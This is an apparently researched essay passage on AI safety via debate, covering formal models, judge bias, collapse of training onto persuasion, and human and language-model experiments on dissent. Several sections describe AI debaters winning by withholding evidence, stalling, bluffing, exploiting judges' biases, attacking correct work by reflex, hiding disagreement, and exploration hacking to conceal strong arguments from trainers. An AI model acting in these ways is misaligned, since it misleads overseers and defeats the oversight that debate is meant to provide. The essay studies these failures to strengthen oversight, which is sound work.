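Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, test the theory with a simple mathematical model. The world consists of many separate facts, called features, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. In each of *N* rounds, each debater reveals one feature. Debaters can't lie about features, because the judge could detect and penalise a lie. The judge updates its beliefs correctly on each feature but ignores the possibility that the debaters chose which features to reveal strategically. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

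If the answer depends on no more than *N* features, the debate reaches the correct answer, because either debater can reveal every relevant feature alone. With one more relevant feature, the result can be as wrong as possible, even though debaters in this model never say anything false.

Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose the honest debater claims that five switches are all on, and the opponent says they are not. Each switch was equally likely to be on or off, and all five are on. In three rounds, the honest debater can reveal only three of them, while the opponent talks about something else. The judge then puts the chance that all five are on at one in four, so the opponent wins. The opponent wins by withholding evidence, which the reward for winning encourages.

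Other questions let a debater stall. Kovařík and Carey describe an unlikely fact that looks like a serious problem but has an equally unlikely fix. A dishonest debater can raise the problem in one turn, and the honest debater then has to spend a turn explaining the fix, or several if the explanation is long. With enough such problems, the dishonest debater can exhaust the judge's patience. Stalling is hard to tell from thorough criticism because the debater keeps raising specific, true and relevant objections.

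In the most unstable debates, each new fact reverses the judge's view and whoever speaks last wins. Developers can check for this without knowing the right answer by running the same debate with the speaking order reversed. If the result changes much, the debate probably isn't a reliable guide to the truth.

Debate does better in the model when the evidence consists of independent points for and against, as it roughly does when someone is choosing a car. The judge can then add up the weight of each point. Suppose that, measured in log-odds (a scale on which independent evidence adds), the points in favour weigh 3, 2, 1 and 1 and the points against weigh 4 and 0.5. The total is 2.5 in favour, or a probability of about 92 percent if the judge began with even odds. After one point from each side, the judge has heard 3 against 4 and leans the wrong way, at 27 percent. A second point from each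 side brings the totals to 5 against 4.5, and the judge leans the right way, at 62 percent.

The teachers' claim about assigned sides looks strongest in this setting. Each debater does best by finding the weightiest points on its own side. Its opinion of the overall balance doesn't matter, and neither does the speaking order. But the judge needs to hear enough of the evidence, because hearing only one good point from each side can mislead it.

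### Imperfect players and biased judges

Kovařík and Carey assume that the debaters play optimally, which trained models won't do. Irving and colleagues list several ways imperfect play could go wrong. Both debaters might learn to be honest and then lose the ability to expose lies, because they no longer encounter any. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while. Training against earlier versions of the debaters may prevent this cycle, but Irving and colleagues don't claim that it always will. If one debater is much stronger than the other, it may also find lies that the other can't refute, though self-play reduces this risk.

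A debater that expects to lose also has a reason to gamble. Suppose an honest argument would reliably win Bob three votes out of eight, while a bluff has a one-in-four chance of winning six and otherwise wins none. If only a majority counts, the honest argument always loses and the bluff wins a quarter of the time. If Bob's reward is its share of the votes, the honest argument earns 0.375 and the bluff averages about 0.19. Both rules are constant-sum, but only the majority rule makes the bluff the better choice. Irving and colleagues suggest graded scores for this reason, but note that a desperate debater may also find a subtle argument that matters.

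The judge's mistakes matter more when they consistently lean in one direction than when they are random. A debater that would win 90 percent of its debates before a perfect judge still wins 66 percent before a judge that reverses the correct verdict at random 30 percent of the time. Random errors weaken the incentive to be right without reversing it, and a majority vote among several judges would reduce them.

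A bias is harder to fix when the judges share it. Irving and colleagues worry that one debater, Alice, might open with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Bob's refutation may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't.

In the earlier example, Alice's appealing false answer stopped being worthwhile once its flaw was exposed more than 29 percent of the time. A flaw is exposed only if Bob finds it and the judge recognises it. If the judge recognises one real flaw in four, only 25 percent of flaws are exposed even if Bob finds them all. The false answer then wins 62.5 percent of the time and the true one 60 percent, so training would favour the false answer.

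## The view that training collapses onto whatever persuades the judge

On the third view, whatever the debaters believe, a reward for winning may not be enough to produce genuine opposition, because winning means persuading one particular judge. If that judge misses too many real flaws, a false answer has a higher expected reward than a true one, and both debaters have the same reason to give it. Two copies of one model that train against that judge will learn the same things about it. They may come to give the same answer or argue in the same style, and a copy that plays the critic may learn to object to everything. Assigning sides prevents the copies from giving the same answer, but it does little about the shared style and can make the constant objecting worse.

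### The same answer

Take a question with two possible answers, X and Y. With the arguments the debaters can make at this stage of training, the judge prefers X to Y 80 percent of the time. If both debaters give the same answer and argue equally well, each wins half the time. A debater's chance of winning is then:

| | Opponent argues X | Opponent argues Y |
|---|---|---|
| Argue X | 50% | 80% |
| Argue Y | 20% | 50% |

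Arguing X gives a debater a better chance of winning whatever the opponent argues, so two debaters with a free choice will both argue X. If one switches to Y on its own, its chance of winning drops from 50 percent to 20. This happens whether X is true, which is the outcome Irving and colleagues hoped for, or false, in which case the debaters have agreed on a mistake that appeals to the judge. They can still compete over who argues better for X, but neither gains by showing that X is wrong.

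Assigning Y to one debater changes the incentives. That debater starts with a 20 percent chance of winning and is rewarded for any increase, so training reinforces an argument that raises the chance to 35 percent. The defender of X loses those 15 points and has to look for a reply. If debaters could choose their answer, training would discourage the same argument, because a debater using it would win 35 percent of the time when it could have won 50 percent with X. Training would favor choosing Y only once Y's chance of winning passed 50 percent.

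If Y is true and the best case for it would win 60 percent of the time, a debater assigned Y can work towards that case gradually. Debaters who can choose what to defend might never find it. But if Y is false, training rewards its defender just as much for each improvement in a misleading argument.

Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in some preliminary debates, and these did no better than training without an opponent. That fits this account, although they give few details and their debates had a proposer and a critic rather than two debaters who each freely chose an answer.

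### What forcing different answers tells the judge

One remedy is to make the debaters give different answers. abramdemski (2020) objected in *How should AI debate be judged?*, on the AI Alignment Forum, that this rule lets the judge infer which answers are probably wrong. If the second debater has to avoid the first one's answer, and the first is competent, the first has usually already taken the best answer. If the designers push both debaters away from the answer they would naturally give, both are probably wrong.

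The effect on the judge can be large. A judge who thinks the first answer is right 90 percent of the time starts at odds of nine to one in its favor. Suppose the second debater then produces evidence that is four times as likely if its own answer is right. That evidence would make a judge who started at even odds 80 percent confident in the second answer, but this judge still gives the first answer a 69 percent chance. The second debater therefore gains little from a good argument, and the first debater can often win without one.

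The post includes a mock debate about the sum of a long list of numbers, before a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. The first debater says 92 and gives no support. The second says 91 and splits it into 50 for the first half of the list and 41 for the second, which gives its opponent something to check. The judge already trusts whoever speaks first, and any further claim would only invite attack, so the first debater refuses to break down its own answer and wins.

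Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2018 proposal, replied that the judging rules can prevent this. A debater that justifies its claim should win if its opponent neither justifies its own claim nor challenges that justification. This works only if the judge follows the rule even when it means ruling for the debater who is probably wrong. The post had already asked whether it was psychologically plausible for a person to judge the way debate requires.

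Rohin Shah suggested discarding debates in which both sides give the same answer. Shah thought training was probably finished if the two sides agreed in nearly every debate. But abramdemski pointed out that two debaters running on the same network might agree long before their answers are any good. Shah also proposed deliberately sampling less likely answers and correcting for how rarely the model gives them, and abramdemski agreed that some version of this would probably work.

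Vanessa Kosoy had always pictured debate as a yes-or-no question with one agent assigned to each side, so that the judge has no reason in advance to favour either agent. According to abramdemski, this greatly reduced the problem, but it also meant that the debaters could not both tell the truth, since one always has to defend a false answer. This setup also suits only some questions, because the most useful answer is sometimes that the question rests on a mistake.

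Kosoy's solution works only if the assignment carries no information, which random assignment ensures. If one debater defends the answer the model would have picked and the other gets whatever is left, a judge who knows which debater is which will again favour the first.

In the same discussion, Scott Garrabrant proposed dropping the shared question. Each side would defend a separate claim and criticise the other's, and the judge would compare their performances. Two copies of a model could then compete even if they agreed about everything. Kosoy doubted that this would fix the judge's bias, because a judge who keeps seeing good answers may get used to giving high scores and stop checking the arguments.

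### The same style

Two debaters with opposite answers can still learn to argue the same way. If a writing style persuades the judge regardless of content, it helps whichever debater uses it, and both will learn it through self-play.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a debater could gain this way. In debates about four detective stories with known solutions, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Over six turns, both sides described the scene, made their arguments and then gave rebuttals.

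The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments or rebuttals to exploit one of four weaknesses in human judgement:

- anchoring, which is giving too much weight to information that comes early
- a preference for longer speeches
- a tendency to overlook logical fallacies
- a tendency to trust technical jargon

They did this sometimes for the side accusing the culprit and sometimes for the other side, which made 64 altered debates alongside the four originals. Each of 369 people read one debate, without having read the story, and picked the suspect they thought was guilty. Those who chose correctly earned an extra 50 cents.

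The altered style moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone. Some styles also changed the content, as the longer speeches included an additional supporting reason and anchoring changed where some information appeared. But the fallacy and jargon versions kept to the original plan of argument and still gave estimates of 7.1 and 7.2 points, so the added content probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

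Liu and colleagues also screened the altered debates with six language-model judges. They showed people a version only if at least one judge moved towards the altered side and none moved away. The results therefore don't show how much jargon helps on average, but they may better indicate what training would produce, because training also selects for whatever persuades a judge.

Participants picked the culprit 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. This gap may not show an advantage to speaking first, because each story kept the same speaking order in every version. The comparison is therefore between two stories and two others, and the first two may have been easier. If the two groups were about the same size, overall accuracy was around 52 percent, little better than guessing between two suspects. Style may matter less in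 debates where the evidence is more useful to the judge.

An 8.6-point effect means that a debater who adopts the style in an otherwise even contest raises its chance of winning from 50 percent to about 59. Its opponent has the same reason to adopt it, and once both do, each is back at 50 percent. Liu and colleagues did not test this, because only one side used an altered style in any debate. If the two effects cancel, the judge might do no worse than before. The judge would do worse if the style took space from arguments, or if it helped false answers more than true ones. Fallacies probably do help false answers more, since the side with the truth needs them less.

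Judges who notice a trick may discount it. The 88 participants who correctly named the altered side chose it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some participants may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. If noticing a trick does protect judges, training will favour tricks they don't notice.

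A persuasive style also works on more questions than a good argument does. When Kenton and colleagues cut their training set to a fifth of its size, the reward from checked answers carried over much less well to new mathematics problems, but the reward from an AI judge carried over almost as well as before. They suspect that a judge makes similar errors from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. If so, a trick learned on one problem would work on most of the others.

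Competition alone doesn't stop a model from learning to exploit the judge. In another run without debate, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions from the same model and rewarded only the one it picked. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge scored solutions one at a time. Neither solution contained any criticism of the other, so the judge had no help choosing between them. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that the problem arises because a model judge shown a candidate answer scores how plausible it looks rather than whether it is correct.

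### Attack by reflex

A critic that earns the share of votes against a solution gets nothing for admitting that the solution is right if the judge agrees.

Suppose a critic reviews 100 solutions, of which 75 are right, and earns one point each time the judge rejects a solution. If the critic admits that a solution is right, the judge always accepts it. If the critic attacks, the judge rejects 80 percent of wrong solutions and 20 percent of right ones. A critic that knew which 25 solutions were wrong and attacked only those would earn 20 points. If it attacked all 100, it would earn 35, because the judge would also reject 15 right solutions. Attacking earns more on average than admitting whenever it has any chance of success, even if the critic is sure that the solution is right.

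The proportion of right solutions also affects which skills the critic develops. When three in four are right, raising the critic's success rate against wrong solutions by 10 percentage points adds 2.5 points of reward per hundred solutions, while the same improvement against right solutions adds 7.5. The reward for getting better at unfair criticism is therefore three times as large, and it becomes nine times as large if the proposer improves until nine solutions in ten are right. However, a convincing objection to a right solution should be harder to find. Anyone who relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is betting that this difficulty outweighs the extra reward.

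Unfair criticism also makes the proposer's reward a much weaker signal of which solutions are right. With the original numbers, a right solution survives 80 percent of the time and a wrong one 20 percent, so the proposer gains 60 percentage points by being right. If the critic learns to defeat 60 percent of right solutions, they survive only 40 percent of the time, and the proposer still gains by being right, but only by 20 points.

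A human reviewer who admits that some work is sound may find that others take the next objection more seriously. This critic lacks that reason to concede. Irving and colleagues treat each debate as an independent game, and a judge that reads every transcript afresh can't reward a critic for its record in earlier debates.

Designers could instead reward the critic whenever the judge reaches the correct verdict. With the original numbers, the critic that attacks only wrong solutions would produce 95 correct verdicts out of 100, compared with 80 for the critic that attacks everything. But this requires knowing which solutions are right, and debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody knows. Another partial fix is to assign the debaters two opposing answers at random. Neither debater can concede, but each defends the truth as often as a falsehood, so the reward doesn't favour practising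 unfair criticism over fair criticism by three to one.

### Why the safety case needs exploration

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a given setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Two of its main claims are that training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the debate game, and that a system in such an equilibrium rarely makes mistakes. In a global equilibrium, neither debater could expect to do better by playing any other way, whereas a local equilibrium only rules out gains from small changes.

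Two debaters that both argue X may be in only a local equilibrium. Suppose the best case for Y would win 60 percent of the time, but smaller steps towards Y would lose. A debater would gain by switching straight to the best case for Y, but not by moving towards it gradually. A proof that debaters are honest in every global equilibrium doesn't cover a pair stuck on X in this way.

Training might get stuck this way by accident. Buhl and colleagues worry more about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a strategy that would earn a high reward so that training won't reinforce it. For example, it might hide a strong counterargument from people by never using it. They think this is the main obstacle, though they say that is mostly a hunch. To rule it out, they want exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards, but they don't yet know how to get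 that evidence. Levelled-off rewards aren't enough, because rewards would also level off for a pair of debaters that was stuck.

One proposed test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against it. If Alice's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that Alice wasn't holding anything back. A similar test would work on debaters that have agreed on X. The developers could freeze one, assign Y to the other and keep training it. If Y rose from 20 percent to 60 percent, the agreement would have been only a local equilibrium. Assigned sides could therefore be a useful check even in a format that normally lets debaters choose their sides.

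Exploration can't correct a biased judge. If the judge prefers a false claim X 80 percent of the time even after hearing the best case for each side, arguing X is the global equilibrium, and more exploration won't lead the debaters away from it. If a style of argument fools the judge, more exploration would only help the debaters find it sooner. Buhl and colleagues say that exploration guarantees are much more useful when developers can trust the reward.

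Their safety case therefore also needs a limit on the judge's systematic errors. They suggest measuring these with trial debates in fields with known answers, such as mathematics, although the results may not carry over to other fields. They also suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claims people tend to get wrong.

### What each kind of collapse would look like in the logs

The win rate in self-play is little help in judging whether training has collapsed onto persuasion, because it can hold steady when neither side is changing or when both are changing at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore played Alice from one point in training against Bob from slightly earlier or later, which shows whether either side is still gaining on the other. This can't show whether the gains come from better mathematics or better persuasion. For that, developers need a check the judge never sees,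 such as Zhou's comparison with known answers.

If the debaters are collapsing onto the same answer, they should open with identical answers on a growing share of questions early on, before accuracy stops improving. High agreement could also mean that training has succeeded, but developers can tell the two apart by checking how often the shared answers are right. Agreement on 95 percent of questions would be alarming if only 60 percent of the shared answers were right.

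If training converges on a style, it should show up in both debaters' speeches, whether they defend true or false answers. Speeches might get longer or use more jargon, whatever the question. Debaters from later in training would beat earlier ones without giving more accurate answers. A more direct test is to rewrite the speeches in plain language, keeping every claim, and have the judge decide again. If many verdicts change, the judge was relying heavily on the wording.

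With a reflex critic, concessions should become rare on right and wrong solutions alike, and the judge should reject more of the right ones. Kenton and colleagues summarise the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is correct and 0 when verdicts have no relation to the truth. Let *a* be the number of right solutions the judge accepts, *b* the wrong ones it rejects, *c* the wrong ones it accepts and *d* the right ones it rejects. The coefficient is then

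(*ab* − *cd*) / √((*a* + *c*)(*a* + *d*)(*b* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

In the example of 100 solutions, a critic that attacks everything starts with *a* = 60, *b* = 20, *c* = 5 and *d* = 15, which gives a coefficient of 0.54. If it learns to make the judge reject 60 percent of right solutions, *a* falls to 30 and *d* rises to 45. The coefficient drops to 0.18, while the critic's reward rises from 35 points to 65. Developers who watched only the reward would think the critic was improving. But rare concessions don't prove that a critic has learned to mislead the judge. In the main experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic almost stopped conceding while the judge's coefficient stayed roughly stable.

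## Whether the advocate's belief changes the quality of opposition

A critic that never concedes is much like a devil's advocate, since the judge knows it would have objected whatever it thought. Nemeth and colleagues ran two experiments on whether objections affect people differently when the speaker believes them. Nemeth describes both in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

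### The same words from a believer and a role-player

In the first experiment, which Nemeth began in 1998, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight ranges in steps of $75,000. Everyone started below $150,000. The experimenters had programmed all the messages that appeared to come from the other participants. In all three conditions, each participant learned that two of the others also wanted low compensation. In one condition, the fourth person agreed. In the other two, the fourth person made identical arguments for high compensation, either as a sincere view or as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request.

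Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter wrote the most thoughts of their own, as opposed to paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts in defence of the position they already held. Nemeth concludes that they were convincing themselves they had been right.

Nemeth compares the devil's advocate with authentic dissent. To show that a devil's advocate entrenches people, the experiment would also need groups with a devil's advocate to list more thoughts in favour of low compensation than groups that met no dissent. Listing more such thoughts is also different from awarding less.

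*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) separated belief from role more carefully. Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed dissenting comments from a script. In one condition the accomplice was presented as a sincere dissenter. In the other three, the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and the group knew that the advocate agreed with the comments, knew that the advocate disagreed with them, or did not know the advocate's view. Afterwards each participant listed as many solutions as possible.

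Only sincere dissent led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ significantly on any measure. Even an advocate known to believe the position they argued had no more effect than one known to believe the opposite.

This result counts against the view that belief is what matters. The sincere dissenter and the believing devil's advocate held the same opinion, everyone knew it, and they used the same words. The only difference was that the devil's advocate had been asked to play a part. Nemeth suggests that a role-player shows less courage than a sincere dissenter and cannot be persuaded. However, Nemeth's account omits the number of participants and the size of the effects, and a small experiment could easily miss a real difference between the three kinds of advocate.

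The scripts held the arguments constant, so neither experiment could show whether believers argue better. Both measured how listeners react to a role, which matters for AI debate only if the judge reacts the same way. Neither experiment gave the group a problem with a right answer, and neither tested red teaming, in which competing teams try to defeat one another. Red teaming is closer to debate training than a lone advocate is, though Nemeth suspects that it also lacks authenticity.

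*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) comes closest to a replication. It describes an experiment with 201 employees and managers in 67 groups of three. In some groups, one member really preferred a different option from the other two, while in others all three agreed. Some groups also used devil's advocacy. If the groups were split evenly, each combination had about 17. Groups that agree tend to look for information supporting the option they already like, and real disagreement did more to prevent this than devil's advocacy did. The real dissenters had no script, so they may have done better because of what they said as well as how others took it.

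Assigning a devil's advocate can also help a group whose members already disagree. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that groups were less likely to keep putting money into a losing course of action when they had both a real difference of opinion and an appointed devil's advocate.

### Appointed critics in management research

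Management researchers have usually asked whether an appointed critic is better than no critic, and their results are more favourable. In a typical experiment, participants read a business case and a plan recommended by experts. Under devil's advocacy, they also get a critique of the plan's assumptions. Under dialectical inquiry, they get a rival plan as well. The comparison group gets only the experts' plan, or tries to reach a consensus.

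Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups given a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups in the other two treatments, one of which was dialectical inquiry. Dialectical inquiry is more like a debate in which each side defends an answer than devil's advocacy is, but criticism alone was more useful in this experiment.

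In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), groups using either method produced better recommendations than their average member, but groups seeking consensus did not.

Some of this research has little to do with the critic's sincerity. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, the experimenters presented the critique in writing or on videotape. *Structuring conflict in individual, face-to-face, and computer-mediated group decision making* (1995) describes an experiment with written consulting reports, in which participants read either an objective critique or an emotional, "carping" one. The objective critique led to better decisions. Groups that met in person and read the carping version considered the fewest alternatives and made the worst decisions, but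 reached agreement in the fewest votes.

That comparison bears on trained critics more directly than Nemeth's does, because neither version involved anyone's beliefs. The tone of the critique alone affected the decision. Bob's use of capital letters and claims of "catastrophic" flaws in the Google DeepMind transcripts look a lot like carping, although a judge model may not react to that tone as an offended committee would.

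*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) cites Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis among the evidence that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry improve group decisions. It also points out a weakness in this research. Both techniques structure the discussion, and that structure might explain the improvement even if dissent contributes nothing.

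### When the group has a right answer to find

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used a task called a hidden profile, in which a group has enough information to find the best option but no member has enough alone. Groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. Candidate C had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six attributes per candidate, with three good and three bad for C and four good and two bad for each of the others. In pretests, 87 percent of students with full information chose C, compared with 11 percent of those with partial information.

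The experimenters asked the students for their preferences and used their answers to form groups, so the disagreements were real. Each group received all the information only if its members mentioned it.

| Preferences before discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |

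Disagreement therefore helped even when everybody was wrong, though the difference between the first two rows is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.044). Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and mentioned 71 percent of the available information, compared with 54 percent. Three-way disagreement was no better than a single dissenter. The last row is harder to interpret because a student who preferred C on partial information may have been unusually perceptive, and the experimenters couldn't assign that preference at random.

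Stasser and Titus found no such benefit in the original hidden-profile experiment, published in 1985. The groups they tried to divide solved the problem 12 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the groups they tried to unite. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues consider their test sounder because they measured preferences first instead of trying to produce them by handing out different information.

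None of their dissenters had an assigned role. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, tested assigned dissent and found that groups solving a murder mystery made better decisions with an appointed devil's advocate than with free discussion. Roberto (2012) describes the advocate's job as questioning assumptions, probing lines of thinking and encouraging people to think differently, so the advocate could ask for missing clues without defending a suspect. Groups with an advocate also had more personal conflict. Waddell and colleagues warn that the improvement in decisions may shrink when the best option is harder to detect.

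The human results conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers measured different outcomes and made different comparisons. Nemeth counted the thoughts and solutions that individuals produced, the management studies rated the recommendation each group chose, and the hidden-profile studies counted correct answers. A devil's advocate can also be worse than a sincere dissenter and still be better than no dissenter.

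Correct answers are the most useful measure for AI debate. The hidden-profile results suggest that opposition helps by bringing out facts that would otherwise go unmentioned. Two copies of a model that have read the same document have no private facts to bring out, although one may notice something the other missed. A debater rewarded for winning can also gain by withholding facts, whereas the students stood to gain only if their whole group was right.

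### Do AI debaters argue better for what they believe?

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether belief changes the speaker's arguments, which Nemeth's scripts had held constant. They started with 300 questions that had no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. One was whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. The debaters were GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

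To measure a model's beliefs, the researchers asked each question five times, required a clear stance in no more than 50 words, and recorded the most common answer. They then paraphrased the question to see whether the answer stayed the same. If any of the four models changed its answer, they dropped the question for all four, which left 145 questions.

The experiment used two formats. In simultaneous debate, both debaters wrote each round without seeing the other's argument for that round. In sequential debate, the second speaker could read the first speaker's latest argument before replying. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words and was not allowed to concede. Every pair of models debated each question twice in each format, for 1,740 debates per format. In the simultaneous debates, each model argued each side once, and the judge read every debate twice, once with the arguments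 in each order.

In the sequential debates and in consultancy, one model read a description of the judge and then chose its stance. Carro and colleagues wrote these descriptions to clash with the model's earlier answers. If the model had put duty above revenge, for example, the judge might be a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side that such a judge seemed likely to favour, but they rarely switched when they had no description. Claude and Gemini switched more often without an opponent, and the two GPT models more often with one.

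A model that chooses a side therefore may not believe it. The wording of the request probably matters. Carro and colleagues told the models that their goal was to convince the judge, whereas Kenton and colleagues, in their 2024 version of open debate, asked the models only the question itself.

All four models won more often when they argued for what they had said they believed. Carro and colleagues gave each model separate Elo ratings for arguing for and against its beliefs, and the first rating was higher for every model. Elo ratings, which are used in chess, measure strength from wins and losses, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64 percent of the time. The models' overall ratings in simultaneous debates were 111 for o3, 13 for Claude, −35 for GPT-4o and −88 for Gemini. Models also won more often in consultancy when they argued for their beliefs, whether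 they had chosen the side or been assigned it.

The quality ratings went the other way. GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own view, without being told which was which. It rated the arguments against that view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. They were also slightly more likely to attack the opponent. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, but they doubt that this applies to AI.

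### Belief or an easier side?

A simpler explanation for both results is that the models may have believed the side that was easier to defend. For example, most people, and presumably most models, think a judge should refuse a bribe. That position needs little support and usually wins, while a defense of accepting the bribe has to be elaborate and usually loses.

The judge's verdicts fit this explanation. In simultaneous debates, the judge picked the same stance on a question 84.5 percent of the time on average, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's own prior views played a substantial part. The debaters also tended to have the same priorities. When keeping a promise meant breaking the law, for instance, they consistently preferred to obey the law.

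Suppose both debaters and the judge think refusing the bribe is right, and the judge rules for refusal 85 percent of the time. A debater then wins 85 percent of its debates when it argues for its belief and 15 percent when it argues against it, even if belief has no effect on how it argues. Having both models argue both sides makes the comparison between models fair, but not the comparison between belief and disbelief, because both models believe the same side in every debate.

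Separating the two requires questions on which models disagree, so that a model that believes a claim and one that rejects it can both argue for it. If anything, the selection of the 145 questions made such disagreements rarer, because it removed every question on which any model wavered.

A similar problem affects the paper's finding about speaking order. In sequential debates, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini. Each pairing had 290 debates, so the second speaker would win 145 on average if order didn't matter, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for about 163 wins or more. The second speaker replies to an argument that the first speaker can't revise, and nobody can answer its own last speech.

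But the first speaker had also chosen its side, while the second had to take the other one. First speakers often chose a side to please the judge described to them, but a different model, instructed to be objective, decided the debates. A first speaker could therefore leave its opponent the side that most models found convincing. This may explain some of the second speaker's advantage, though probably not all of it.

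### What belief means for a model

Carro and colleagues measured whether a model gives the same answer when a question is repeated and when it is reworded. They call this measure relatively weak. A model could pass by repeating a stock answer from its training. The questions also had no correct answers, so the researchers could not check accuracy, which some philosophers consider essential to testing a model's beliefs.

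The important question for supervision is whether models argue differently when they oppose their own answers. Carro and colleagues found no sign that the models argued lazily for sides they had rejected. If anything, those arguments contained more evidence. But nobody checked whether the evidence was true, so the models may have argued just as fluently with made-up evidence.

In self-play, two copies of a model usually share the same view, so assigning them opposite sides makes one copy argue against it. If belief helps a debater win, the other copy would have an advantage. With a gap of 100 Elo points, it would win 64 percent of debates in which the two cases were equally strong. This would help the judge when the model was right, but when the model was wrong, it would make the judge more likely to accept the mistake that the debate was supposed to expose.

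### Models that drop the role or keep quiet

Carro and colleagues forbade their debaters to concede. Dietrich (2026), in *When Roles Fail*, found that models often abandoned their assigned roles in a system that grades political statements. In this system, one model reads each statement critically, one charitably and one neutrally. A separate model, Mistral Large, classified the stance of each piece of reasoning. As the charitable reader, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed charitable in only 15 of 150 texts.

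A second prompt instructed Claude to look for the valid core of a statement even when a fact-check contradicted it. With this prompt, Claude stayed charitable in all 44 texts where it had rated the statement's factual quality positively, in 18 of the 35 with a neutral rating, and in none of the 71 with a negative rating. Dietrich concludes that facts can override a role however the prompt is worded. But both prompts also gave fact-checks priority over the role, so Claude may have been following instructions. Mistral Large stayed charitable more often than Claude (67 percent versus 39 percent), but it also did the classifying.

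The critic failed in the opposite direction. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed critical in about 80 percent of texts, but it sometimes endorsed well-supported claims. In two runs out of five, for example, it defended the statement that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run, which mainstream economists generally accept. Dietrich counts this as a failure because the system needs three distinct perspectives. If the critic's own view is reliable, however, this behavior could help a judge find errors, because a critic that stops objecting to true statements gives the judge information that a perfectly obedient critic would not.

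Models that disagree may also withhold their disagreement. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, gave hidden-profile problems to teams of language models. After each round, they asked each model for its answer again in a separate query and told it that nobody would see the reply. Like Carro and colleagues, they don't claim that this private answer is what the model believes. But comparing it with the public answer shows how often a model publicly adopts the majority's answer when its private answer is different.

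They also built a simple mathematical model of such teams. Let *c* be the chance that an agent who disagrees with the majority hides it, and *a* the chance that an agent who hides its view also adopts the majority's answer in private. Let *γ* be the net rate at which seeing dissent moves agents towards the right answer. When nearly everyone is wrong, the few who are right multiply each round by

1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*.

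The correct minority grows only if *c*, the fraction of the time agents hide their disagreement, is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). With *a* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.6, the limit is about 55 percent. The minority grows by 16 percent a round if agents hide their disagreement 40 percent of the time, and shrinks by 17 percent if they hide it 70 percent of the time.

Across nine language models, the further a team was above its own limit, the less discussion helped. Agents hid less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. They exchanged only a recommendation and at most one clue per round, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well they could have argued.

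In four of the models, Mansuri and colleagues also controlled whether agents could hide their views. Forcing agents to go along with the majority removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. Forcing them to state their private answers helped only GPT-4o-mini, whose public and private answers had often differed. The other three models had little hidden disagreement to bring out. Assigning the opposite side to an agent running one of those three would have produced an objection, but the agent would have had to find reasons for it.

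## What arguing an assigned side does to the arguer's beliefs and rigour

People who have to find reasons for an assigned position tend to end up believing it a little. Day had hoped that switch-side debate would do nearly the opposite and teach detachment. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) tested how arguing an assigned side affects belief at real debating tournaments, where the organisers assign sides at random.

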